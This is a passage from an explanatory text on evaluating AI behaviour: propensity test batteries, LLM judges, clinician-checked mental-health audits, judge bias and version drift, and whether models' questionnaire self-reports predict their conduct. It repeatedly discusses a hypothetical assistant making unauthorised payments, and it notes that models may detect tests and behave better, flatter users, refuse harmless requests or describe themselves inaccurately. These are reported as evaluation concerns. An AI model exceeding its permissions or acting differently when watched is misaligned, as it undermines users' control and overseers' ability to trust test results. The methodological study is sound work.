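The Rasch model assumes that more of the measured quality is always better. That doesn't hold for many tendencies of AI systems. For example, an assistant can take too many or too few risks with a company's money. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model that allows for this. It covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion and conformity, each on a scale from −3 to +3. Each item has a range of propensity levels within which a system is expected to choose the right answer. Outside that range, the system's bias is strong enough to lead it to a wrong answer.

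Experts wrote a description of each level. Near 0, a moderate incentive is enough to override the bias. At −2 or +2, only a matter of survival overrides it, and at −3 or +3 nothing does. In one example for cooperativeness, a drone can either synchronise with five others to lift a heavy beam or try to lift it alone.

GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items. Each gives a goal and three options: one that serves the goal, one that follows the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. Each item is meant to separate two neighbouring levels. If it separates −3 from −2, a system at −3 should follow the bias and a system from −2 to +3 should serve the goal, so the stored label is "−2 to +3". The six possible labels appear equally often within each propensity.

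Finally, GPT-5.1 used the matching rubric to judge each item's range without being given the stored label. It gave a readable answer for 8,374 items. Both ends of its range were within one level of the stored label's for 83.2% of these items, and the two ranges were identical for 30.5%.

The 83.2% near-agreement shows that GPT-5.1 could usually tell which direction of bias an item was about, but it gives little reason to think that the items separate −2 from −1. Three of the six labels start at −3 and end at 0, +1 or +2. The other three start at −2, −1 or 0 and end at +3. An annotator could work out only which end of the scale an item is about, then always answer "−3 to +1" for one end and "−1 to +3" for the other. Without judging how strong a bias the item could detect, this annotator would be within one level on every item and exactly right on a third of them, beating GPT-5.1 on both measures.

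The rubrics may be part of the problem. For instance, the lowest level of cooperativeness covers tasks that a system at −3 "will fail", but the next sentence describes such a system as solving them. Even so, GPT-5.1 matched 62.1% of the cooperativeness labels exactly, more than on any other of the larger sets of items. It matched 6.2% on psychopathy.

Romero and colleagues state that they have checked only internal consistency, that no ground truth exists for the ranges, and that they haven't estimated any AI system's propensity. In an earlier study, researchers used the same model on four propensities, including risk aversion. They instructed language models to behave at chosen levels from −3 to +3, then estimated each language model's level from its answers. Doing this for all 28 propensities would at least show whether the scores change when a system's instructions change.

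## Whether observer ratings measure the behaviour

The finance director now has a permission score for each assistant. The raters agree reasonably well and the company chose its scoring rule carefully, but the score may still measure something other than overstepping. The company needs evidence from outside the ratings to claim that the score measures overstepping.

### What counts as evidence

The items have to cover the full behaviour the form is meant to measure. The company could ask staff who didn't help write the form to collect cases in which an assistant exceeded its permissions, then check whether each case would fail at least one item. If some of the worst cases pass every item, the form is too narrow.

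The score should also agree with a different measure of the same behaviour. The payment log is a good choice because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript. Agreement with a second group of raters using the same form is weaker evidence, since any flaw in the form's wording affects both groups.

Raters can agree on a score that partly measures something other than the intended behaviour. An assistant's permission score, for example, shouldn't depend on how polite it is. The score should also predict behaviour outside the test. Assistants that score well on test tasks in August should make fewer unauthorised payments in real work in September than those that score poorly.

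### Two behaviours, two methods

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod table to check agreement and separation together. It shows the correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In this invented example, people and an LLM judge have rated many assistants for caution with money and for candour about mistakes. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

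| | Caution, people | Candour, people | Caution, judge | Candour, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, people | (0.80) | | | |
| Candour, people | 0.30 | (0.75) | | |
| Caution, judge | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.95) | |
| Candour, judge | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 | (0.94) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate well, and here the correlations are 0.60 for caution and 0.35 for candour. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which here are 0.50 and 0.25. Caution meets this second rule, but candour does not, because the judge's candour ratings correlate more strongly with people's ratings of caution (0.50) than with their ratings of candour (0.35).

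The same-trait correlations should also be higher than those between different traits measured by one method. The judge's ratings of caution and candour correlate at 0.85, which is higher than either same-trait correlation. People's ratings of the two traits correlate at only 0.30, so the assistants' behaviour probably doesn't explain the judge's high correlation. The judge's two ratings seem to be very reliable measures of a single general impression of each assistant.

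### The ceiling that unreliability sets

A low correlation between two methods can also come from noise. Random error in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between rated caution and logged caution is 0.80. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.54. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.67.

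*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides real data for this. Contreras collected 2,500 answers from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Between them, three LLM judges rated all the answers on five behaviours, though no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. The last column below shows each correlation divided by the square root of the human reliability, which corrects for noise in the human ratings but not in the judges' ratings.

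| Behaviour | Human-judge correlation | Reliability of human scores | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

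Verbosity has one of the weaker correlations before correction for unreliability, but the strongest afterwards. The correlation for deference stays low, so people and judges may mean different things by "deference". These figures are rough because they come from only 25 models. The 95% interval for the uncorrected verbosity correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.82, and the correction magnifies the error by dividing by a small, uncertain reliability.

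The LLM judges' verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's answers, compared with 0.44 for people's scores. Contreras takes this as an example of LLM judges' known bias towards length, but noise in the human ratings could explain most of the gap, because correcting the human figure for unreliability raises it to about 0.79.

The corrected figure describes what error-free ratings would show, but if a company acts on the noisy ratings, the noise still affects its decisions. Agreement between methods can also mislead, since the models' self-reports of responsiveness matched the judges' ratings more closely than people's ratings.

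### Clinicians check an automated audit

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report human checks of an automated behaviour rating in enough detail for readers to examine them. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model plays a user and another judges the replies. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations. The judge scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health risk, including a general one called "concerning behaviour".

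These are the main checks on the scores for concerning behaviour:

| Raters compared | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Whole conversations | r = 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and one psychiatrist | Whole conversations | ICC = 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and individual clinicians | Single exchanges | r = 0.49 |
| Two clinicians | Single exchanges | r = 0.41 |

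The last two rows come from 488 ratings that 27 doctors gave to 375 exchanges, each a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Of these exchanges, 104 had ratings from at least two doctors.

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement, because a clinician agreed more with the judge (0.49) than with another clinician (0.41). That is fair, but 0.41 is easy to beat, since two clinicians who each make many errors will agree poorly. If 0.41 represents the reliability of one clinician, a perfect judge would correlate with that clinician at √0.41, or 0.64. Correcting the judge's correlation for the clinicians' noise gives 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. The judge seems to capture much of what clinicians' ratings have in common, but not all of it.

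The 0.49 may also overstate the agreement. The researchers chose similar numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels, which gives more extreme cases than an ordinary sample might contain and usually raises a correlation. They also subtracted each clinician's average score, so differences in how harshly clinicians score don't lower the figure. All 27 clinicians were verified doctors, but 17 gave no specialty and none of the other 10 reported being a psychiatrist.

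The psychiatrist's ICC of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge can assess a whole conversation. But he was one of the researchers and had helped write the simulated users and select the 13 aspects of risk, so he probably shared the other researchers' understanding of the form, which an outside psychiatrist wouldn't have.

In another check, the researchers told Grok-4 to write replies showing either very low or very high levels of each risk. The judge typically scored the high-risk reply above the low-risk one in 98% of pairs. This shows that the judge can recognise extreme examples. However, Grok-4 had been given the risk description from the judge's own form, and telling a 1 from a 10 is much easier than telling a 4 from a 6.

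It is harder to show that the 13 scores measure separate things. A single dimension accounted for 62.4% of their variance and correlated at 0.97 with concerning behaviour. The judge's general impression may have influenced every score (a halo effect), or the risks may really occur together. When Grok-4 followed instructions to show particular risks, the pattern of scores moved in roughly the expected directions, so the scores don't reflect only a general impression.

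### When two judges share a bias

The correlation of 0.91 between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 isn't directly comparable with the 0.49 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the clinicians, since the first is for whole conversations and the second for single exchanges. Whole conversations may be easier to rank because their scores reflect more evidence.

Suppose, though, that two judges also correlated at 0.91 on single exchanges. This invented breakdown of each judge's variance would fit all the figures:

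| Source of a judge's scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Risk, as clinicians understand it | 59% |
| A bias that both judges share | 32% |
| The judge's own random error | 9% |

The judges would correlate with each other at 0.59 + 0.32, or 0.91. Each would correlate with a clinician whose reliability is 0.41 at √(0.59 × 0.41), or 0.49. The 0.32 is bias the judges share, which would make up nearly a third of the variance in their ratings and raise their agreement with each other.

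If two judge models' ratings correlated at only 0.59 on single exchanges, random error would explain the whole gap between the judges and the clinicians, without any shared bias. Having both models rate the same 375 exchanges would show which explanation fits better. Even then, an apparent bias might reflect something real that the clinicians overlooked.

Language models can easily share biases because developers train them on similar text and often tune them towards similar ideas of a good answer. In an apparent example, Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated most of a decision model's confident errors. Using judges from different developers will help only with biases that the judges don't all share.

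In the mental-health audit, judges from Anthropic and OpenAI were not generally more lenient towards their own developer's models. In a narrower test with four judges, however, judges scored replies from the same model as themselves as less concerning than the other judges did. This matters because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best result, also played the users and scored individual turns. When the researchers repeated Claude's audit with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's average concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that the next-best chatbot received in the original audit. They say this rules out favouritism, but GPT-5 may be more or less severe than the Claude judge. A proper comparison would have GPT-5 audit the other chatbots too.

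### Change the behaviour and see whether the rating changes

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test. A valid judge should give the same verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the behaviour being measured, such as new formatting, and a different verdict after an edit that does. The test needs both parts because a judge that calls every transcript safe would pass the first, and one that changes its verdict after any edit would pass the second.

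In one study, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer and which were harmless. Under settings that kept verdicts the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer. The edits were small, and the researchers converted numerical scores into verdicts, so a judge could have noticed a change without its score crossing the boundary between verdicts. Even so, the judges' consistency on harmless edits was clearly a poor guide to whether their verdicts would change when the right answer did.

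All seven judges detected increases in a claim's scope better than increases in its certainty. For example, they would more readily detect a change from "this basin" to "all basins" than one from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves".

These were scientific claims rather than accounts of an assistant's actions, so the company can use the same method to test the permission form but can't assume the same percentages. It can take a transcript in which the user says "go ahead and pay" and delete only that line, which should change the verdict. It can then restore the line and make the assistant's messages longer or more polite, which shouldn't change the verdict. The company would learn more about whether the judge notices permission from twenty such pairs than from another hundred ratings by a second judge.

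Chen and colleagues also warn that human labels can be a poor test. On five public sets of pairwise labels, simple programs that used only features such as length and formatting reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. Guessing would get half right, so the low end isn't very impressive, but the high end is a concern. In one set, RewardBench, the designers tried to control for length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so always picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. Part of a judge's agreement with such labels can therefore come from surface features rather than content.

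### Similar correlations, different marks

A judge can rank cases reasonably well and still give the wrong scores. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit from August 2026, had 12 language models mark 977 essays that students had written in Portuguese to practise for Brazil's national school examination. The judges filled in the same kind of form that raters use for AI behaviour.

All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed widely in severity, which correlation doesn't measure. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 points below. On a second set of essays in English, the two trained human markers differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%.

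The difference becomes serious when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed on the human marks but failed on one severe judge's scores. Adjusting those scores against 100 essays with known human marks cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed on the judge's scores and failed on the human marks. A fixed adjustment can correct a judge's severity, but it cannot make the judge rank the essays as the human markers did.

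Asking the same judge again didn't help either. Its scores were already quite repeatable, and averaging them made the result more precise but didn't remove the bias. Scoring each aspect in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect.

The audit also compared judges before and after a change of version:

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
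| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts don't go in a consistent direction within one family. They might come from the models or from the software that serves them. Either way, if the company upgrades its judge between spring and autumn, comparing old and new scores could make its assistant appear much safer or more dangerous when the assistant hasn't changed.

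To detect a shift in ratings when the judge changes, the company should keep a fixed set of old transcripts and have each new judge rate them. In the audit, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest required about 100. The company should do this while the old judge is still available, because providers can withdraw access to a model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during the audit.

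### The rater's settings and the patient's depression

Even when the model version stays the same, small choices about how to run a judge can change its ratings. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats, views of the conversation and scoring rules to make 880 raters. Each rated 189 interviews with people who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The study therefore covers language models' ratings of people, not of AI behaviour.

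In the analysis of summed symptom scores, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance and stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Other choices of setting and combinations of factors accounted for the rest. These shares depend on which configurations a researcher includes, and Lin deliberately included a wide range, so they don't show that the average clinic's rater would be this arbitrary.

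A common standard for ranking patients is an AUC of at least 0.70, which means that a model scores a person who screened positive above one who didn't at least 70% of the time. Models that met this standard still disagreed about whether to flag a person in 40% of cases. Of two models with almost the same AUC, one would flag 24 people out of 100 and the other would flag 80. In one test, "A" meant "not at all" and "D" meant "nearly every day". Reversing the order of the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, although the interviews and questions were the same.

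In the same study, Cronbach's alpha was poor evidence of validity. Its median was 0.91, but across raters it was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how well they ranked the patients. Agreement between different wordings of the same instructions had a correlation of 0.71 with ranking performance. Rewording the instructions is therefore a useful check for poor rankings, though choosing the most stable configuration did no better than using the questionnaire's own wording and numerical answers.

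It was hard to test whether the raters measured depression specifically, because people's own scores for depression and post-traumatic stress correlated at 0.84. Only 4% of the raters followed the depression scores significantly more closely than the post-traumatic stress scores, but even an excellent rater would have struggled to separate the two. For the same reason, a company that wants to show its form measures caution and not politeness needs to test it on some assistants that are cautious but rude and others that are polite but reckless.

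Adjusting the flagging threshold with 40 labelled patients raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved disagreement to 20%. Most of the original disagreement was about how many people to flag, which a new threshold can fix, but it can't fix disagreement about which people to flag. Similarly, a calibrated judge of AI behaviour might estimate an assistant's breach rate well enough but still misidentify which behaviours were breaches.

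Lin used models with at most 21 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering, so the best current judges may be more consistent. A company can check this by rating its own transcripts with several reasonable configurations and comparing the results with expert ratings.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND made such a comparison. They tested five ways of setting up an LLM grader on essays, biology tasks and the detection of chatbots' harmful replies. When the grader was given one complete rubric, its error against expert grades was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches.

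That seems to contradict the experience of the VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen developers, who found that separate questions worked better. But Dev and colleagues wanted a single score close to an expert's overall grade, whereas the other teams also wanted to know which behaviours occurred. A grader can match an expert's overall impression without identifying the right failure. The disagreement is a good reason to test both arrangements against experts before using either.

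### Which cases judges get wrong

An overall correlation doesn't show where a judge will fail. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* used the many-facet Rasch model to compare eight human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 AI-generated news summaries, but the ratings concerned writing quality rather than what an assistant did for a user.

Human and LLM estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers then measured how far each rating was from the value predicted by the Rasch model, given the summary's quality and the rater's severity, and called a case "hard" if these gaps were large. Human and LLM hardness correlated at only 0.145, so people and language models mostly gave erratic ratings on different cases. With expert raters and the larger language models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness was still weak.

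Noise must account for some of this, because an average gap based on a few raters isn't very reliable, and unreliability lowers the correlation. But people and language models also had trouble with different criteria. Using each group's overall median as the cut-off, 74.7% of factual consistency ratings were hard for language models and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Checking consistency means comparing a summary with its source, much as a rater must compare an assistant's report with its log. It would be sensible to have people check more of the judge's ratings on items that require this kind of comparison.

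UPHELD, the collection of dialogues from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, seems at first to show the opposite. Its annotators compared a language model's reply with one by a professional writer, and agreed only modestly (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33). The researchers then grouped the replies by how many of the five annotators had given the most common answer:

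| Annotators who agreed | Individual annotators matching that answer | LLM judge, five levels | LLM judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The judge did better where people agreed. The researchers suggest this may be because people and the judge find the same cases difficult. But when only two annotators out of five choose the "correct" answer, that answer might change with a new set of annotators, so even a perfect judge would often appear wrong. The study of news summaries avoided this problem by measuring difficulty separately within each group, which may be why it found so little overlap.

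The bottom row is more informative about the judge itself. Even when all five people agreed, the five-level judge gave a different answer 37% of the time, which human disagreement can't explain. The yes-or-no judge matched them far more often, but its question was easier.

Testing a judge only on cases where all the raters agree can make it look more accurate than it is. In UPHELD, annotators agreed most about replies that the researchers had chosen at random or made by rephrasing the writer's own words, which are easy cases. The company should report accuracy separately for clear and disputed transcripts, and make sure that the clear ones include some difficult breaches.

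### Do the transcripts resemble real use?

Perfect ratings of the wrong conversations would still give the wrong breach rate. Suppose half of the company's test tasks tempt the assistant to make an unauthorised payment, but only 5% of real tasks do. These rates are invented:

| | Breaches on tempting tasks | Breaches on ordinary tasks | Breach rate in the test | Breach rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
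| Assistant X | 30% | 2% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Assistant Y | 20% | 4% | 12% | 4.8% |

Y looks safer in the test but oversteps more often in real use. The test is still useful, because tempting tasks show what each assistant does under pressure and produce enough breaches to study. But the company should report the two kinds of task separately, then weight each by how often it occurs in practice.

The mental-health audit has a similar limitation. Its simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, so the scores don't show how often a typical vulnerable user would get a harmful reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", but that seems wrong, because users who aren't trying to provoke a failure may well encounter fewer of them. Real patients may also say things that none of the 30 simulated users did.

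The study's use of long conversations is a strength, because concerning behaviour increased as the conversations continued. A test with one message and one reply would have missed much of it. But the doctors saw only single exchanges, and a reassuring reply that looks kind on its own may look harmful to someone who can see that it is the eighth in a row.

UPHELD gave language models more context, but professional writers wrote all the earlier turns and each model wrote only the next one. Comparisons are fair because every model continues the same conversation, but they don't show how a model performs after its own earlier mistakes have affected the conversation.

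The system under test may also differ from the one people use. The audit accessed its chatbots through APIs, without the extra instructions, safety filters or memory of the user that a consumer product might have, so its results are about the underlying models. If the invoice assistant's real payment tool requires confirmation and the test version doesn't, the test could make the assistant look worse than it is in use.

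A model could also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was in an audit. This is weak reassurance, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. The doctors found most of the simulated messages plausible and called only 1% clearly artificial. But they judged each message separately, and a series of plausible messages that all push towards the same failure could look like a test.

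The best check is to mix a random sample of real transcripts in with the test transcripts and have the same raters apply the form to both. The real transcripts should be used with users' permission and have private details removed. Suppose the weighted test result predicts that assistant X will overstep in 3.4% of real tasks, but the raters find breaches in 9% of the real transcripts. X may have behaved better in the test because it detected it was being tested, or the test may have left out a common kind of breach. The company can start by reading the breaches in the real transcripts and rerunning those tasks as tests.

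## What an AI system's answers about itself measure

Rating transcripts is slow, so the finance director suggests asking the assistants directly. Each would fill in a questionnaire with statements such as "I ask before I make a payment", and the company would choose the assistant with the most cautious answers. This would be a good way to choose only if assistants that report more caution also behave more cautiously.

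### How to give a model a questionnaire

A person fills in a questionnaire from top to bottom, so earlier answers can influence later ones. With a language model, researchers can prevent this by putting each item in a new conversation, as Contreras did with 25 models. Each conversation opened with a note that there were no correct answers. The model then rated how well one statement described its "typical behavior", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It had to reply with only a number in a fixed format.

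Contreras repeated this 30 times for every item, with the models' usual randomness left on, and averaged the answers. The probability of each possible answer is available for seven of the models, and the averages matched those probabilities almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999), so more runs would have added very little.

Some statements describe the opposite of the behaviour being measured, so researchers reverse the scores for those statements. On a five-point scale, the reversed score is 6 minus the answer. If an assistant averages 4.4 on "I ask before I make a payment" and 1.8 on "I act first and explain afterwards", the second score becomes 4.2, and the assistant's score for caution is the average of the two, 4.3.

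### What distorts the answers

Reversed statements help expose a tendency to agree with everything. An assistant that answers 4 to both payment statements gets a 4 and a 2 after reverse scoring, which average to a neutral 3. Without the reversed statement, it would have scored 4 and looked cautious. Contreras cites work by Dorner and colleagues in which this tendency shifted models' answers by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

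A model may also be more likely to choose an option because of its position in the list. Contreras shuffled the options in multiple-choice items on every run but always listed the agree/disagree options from 1 to 5, so averaging 30 runs could not remove any order bias from those answers.

Contreras also cites Gupta and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing the prompt could give the same model practically the opposite personality. Contreras used only one prompt, but one way to test for this effect is to put the same items in several prompts and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

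Finally, models tend to give answers that make them look good. Salecha and colleagues, cited by Contreras, found that models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items in one conversation. Using a new conversation for each item should reduce this shift, but some statements make the desirable answer obvious even on their own. Contreras found that models uniformly disagreed with statements about doing something "unnecessarily", and so used milder wording such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

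The company's questionnaire would have this problem too. Every assistant would probably agree strongly with "I respect the limits that users set", so the item would not help the company choose between them.

### Refusals are missing answers

A model may reply, "As an AI, I don't have habits or preferences." This is a kind of don't-know answer, and dropping it can bias the score, just as dropping a rater's "cannot tell" does.

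Suppose a caution questionnaire has five items about everyday tasks and five about dangerous requests. If they answered every item, assistants X and Y would both average 5 on the everyday items and 2 on the dangerous ones. X answers everything and scores 3.5. Y refuses to answer the items about dangerous requests, so the researchers drop those items and Y scores 5. Y looks far more cautious only because its refusals were dropped. Researchers should report refusals for each item and model, and compare models only on items that both answered.

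A refusal sometimes answers the question. One of Contreras's 300 items is about whether the model often points out that it is an AI and has no personal preferences. A model that replies "As an AI, I have no personal preferences" has done what the item describes, so dropping that reply would remove good evidence that the model should agree with the item.

No model in this study refused more than 0.1% of the time. In contrast, Contreras cites work by Xie and colleagues in which major models refused about 30% of items from standard human questionnaires. The rate may be low here because the items are about observable behaviour, or because the required number format discourages any other reply. If the format is the reason, it works like removing the "don't know" box, and some of the numbers may be little better than guesses.

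Some scoring methods rule out refusals. The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, "1" to "5", instead of letting it write a reply. This gives a score even if the model would almost certainly have written "As an AI" instead.

### The case for personality tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of giving questionnaires to models. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in 2025. The team gave 18 models two tests of the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), one with 300 items and one with 44. They also gave the models 11 questionnaires on related subjects, such as aggression and creativity.

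To calculate correlations within one model, the researchers needed its answers to vary. They combined 50 short character descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model, and each one answered every questionnaire.

Large models trained to follow instructions answered the personality tests consistently. For a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters and this training, measures of internal consistency such as Cronbach's alpha were in the mid to high 0.90s. Without the training, the same model's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the traits. The two tests also agreed. For the largest PaLM model and GPT-4o, their scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average, well above the correlations between different traits.

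Agreement between questionnaires isn't evidence about behaviour, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts. Each prompt set one trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives like "talkative" with qualifiers like "a bit" or "extremely". A separate program estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

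This shows that a model can play a character consistently in a questionnaire and in a post. It is much weaker evidence that a questionnaire predicts how a model behaves when it has no character to play, because the same prompt determined both the answers and the posts. In nearly all the models, the level set by the prompt correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.80 or more. Its correlation with the posts averaged between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. Two measures that follow the same prompt this closely would correlate with each other at very roughly 0.5 to 0.8 even if they had nothing else in common.

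Agreement between the two personality tests may also partly reflect reading ability. A model that has learned that "talkative" and "the life of the party" describe similar people can give matching answers to both. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since the scores improved along with models' performance on tests of language understanding.

Critics object that human personality tests may not fit language models, because the traits they measure come from studying how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Contreras cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which factor analysis of models' answers did not recover the Big Five. In Contreras's own data, Cronbach's alpha for extraversion was 0.932 with only the positively worded items, but 0.167 with the reversed items added. If such a test fails to predict behaviour, the cause could be the borrowed traits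 or the models' self-reports.

### Three hundred items written for AI systems

Contreras tried to separate these explanations with a questionnaire on 12 tendencies that researchers had already seen vary between models, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. Each tendency had 20 agree/disagree statements and five scenarios with four possible responses each. Contreras ran all 300 items 30 times on each of 25 models from 17 developers, which gave about 225,000 answers.

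Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one factor. The same factors appeared in the first and last 15 runs, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.930 for each. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their original factor. Verbosity was the least stable factor, because its pattern changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. The five factors also fitted the data poorly in formal tests, so the evidence for them comes from replication.

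Contreras then compared the self-reports with how the 151 people and three LLM judges rated the same models' answers to 20 everyday prompts. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.72) |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 (−0.30 to 0.50) |
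| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.12) |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.26) |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 (−0.12 to 0.49) |
| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.23) |

People and judges agreed with each other much better, with an average correlation of 0.51. Self-reports could be badly wrong for individual models. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it almost two standard deviations below average for guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

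The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful relationship for any one factor. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40. The average is more precise, with an upper limit of only 0.18.

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the result. Their reliability averages 0.44 across the five factors, and correcting for this raises even the upper limit to only about 0.27. The same ratings also correlated at 0.51 with those of the judges. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other factor, yet its correlation with self-reports was slightly negative.

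A better objection is that the 20 prompts may have given the models too few chances to show each behaviour. For example, only four were meant to bring out guardedness, and they did not require it. The average correlation stayed near zero when only the four relevant prompts for each factor were used, but this check is weak evidence because there were so few ratings per model.

Verbosity is the partial exception. Correcting for noise in both measures raises its correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, though the uncorrected interval includes zero. The self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) and did slightly better at predicting how often it offered further help (0.35). The models' answers may therefore reflect a habit of adding offers and preambles more than length.

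On responsiveness, self-reports correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). Contreras calculated a p-value of 0.042 for the difference, without correcting for the choice of one factor out of five. The judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59, so if all three measured a single underlying quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

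The result still suggests that a company could be misled if it checked its questionnaire only against an LLM judge, because it might take 0.53 as good support. Developers train models to write text that fits a certain picture of a helpful assistant, and that picture may influence both a model's description of itself and a judge's ratings. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the link between the two.

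### From statements to choices

The questionnaire's agree/disagree statements and scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies, but the two sets of scores were essentially unrelated across models, with an average correlation of −0.067. For example, an assistant could agree that it asks before acting and then choose "pay now" in a scenario about an overdue bill. In a multitrait-multimethod table, two methods that measure the same tendency should agree. Noise may have lowered the correlation because there were only five scenarios per tendency, but there is little sign that the two methods measured a shared trait.

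Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this gap with far more scenarios in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe how a model advises users. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement about recommending this to other people. From 155 such statements they produced 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it.

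In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

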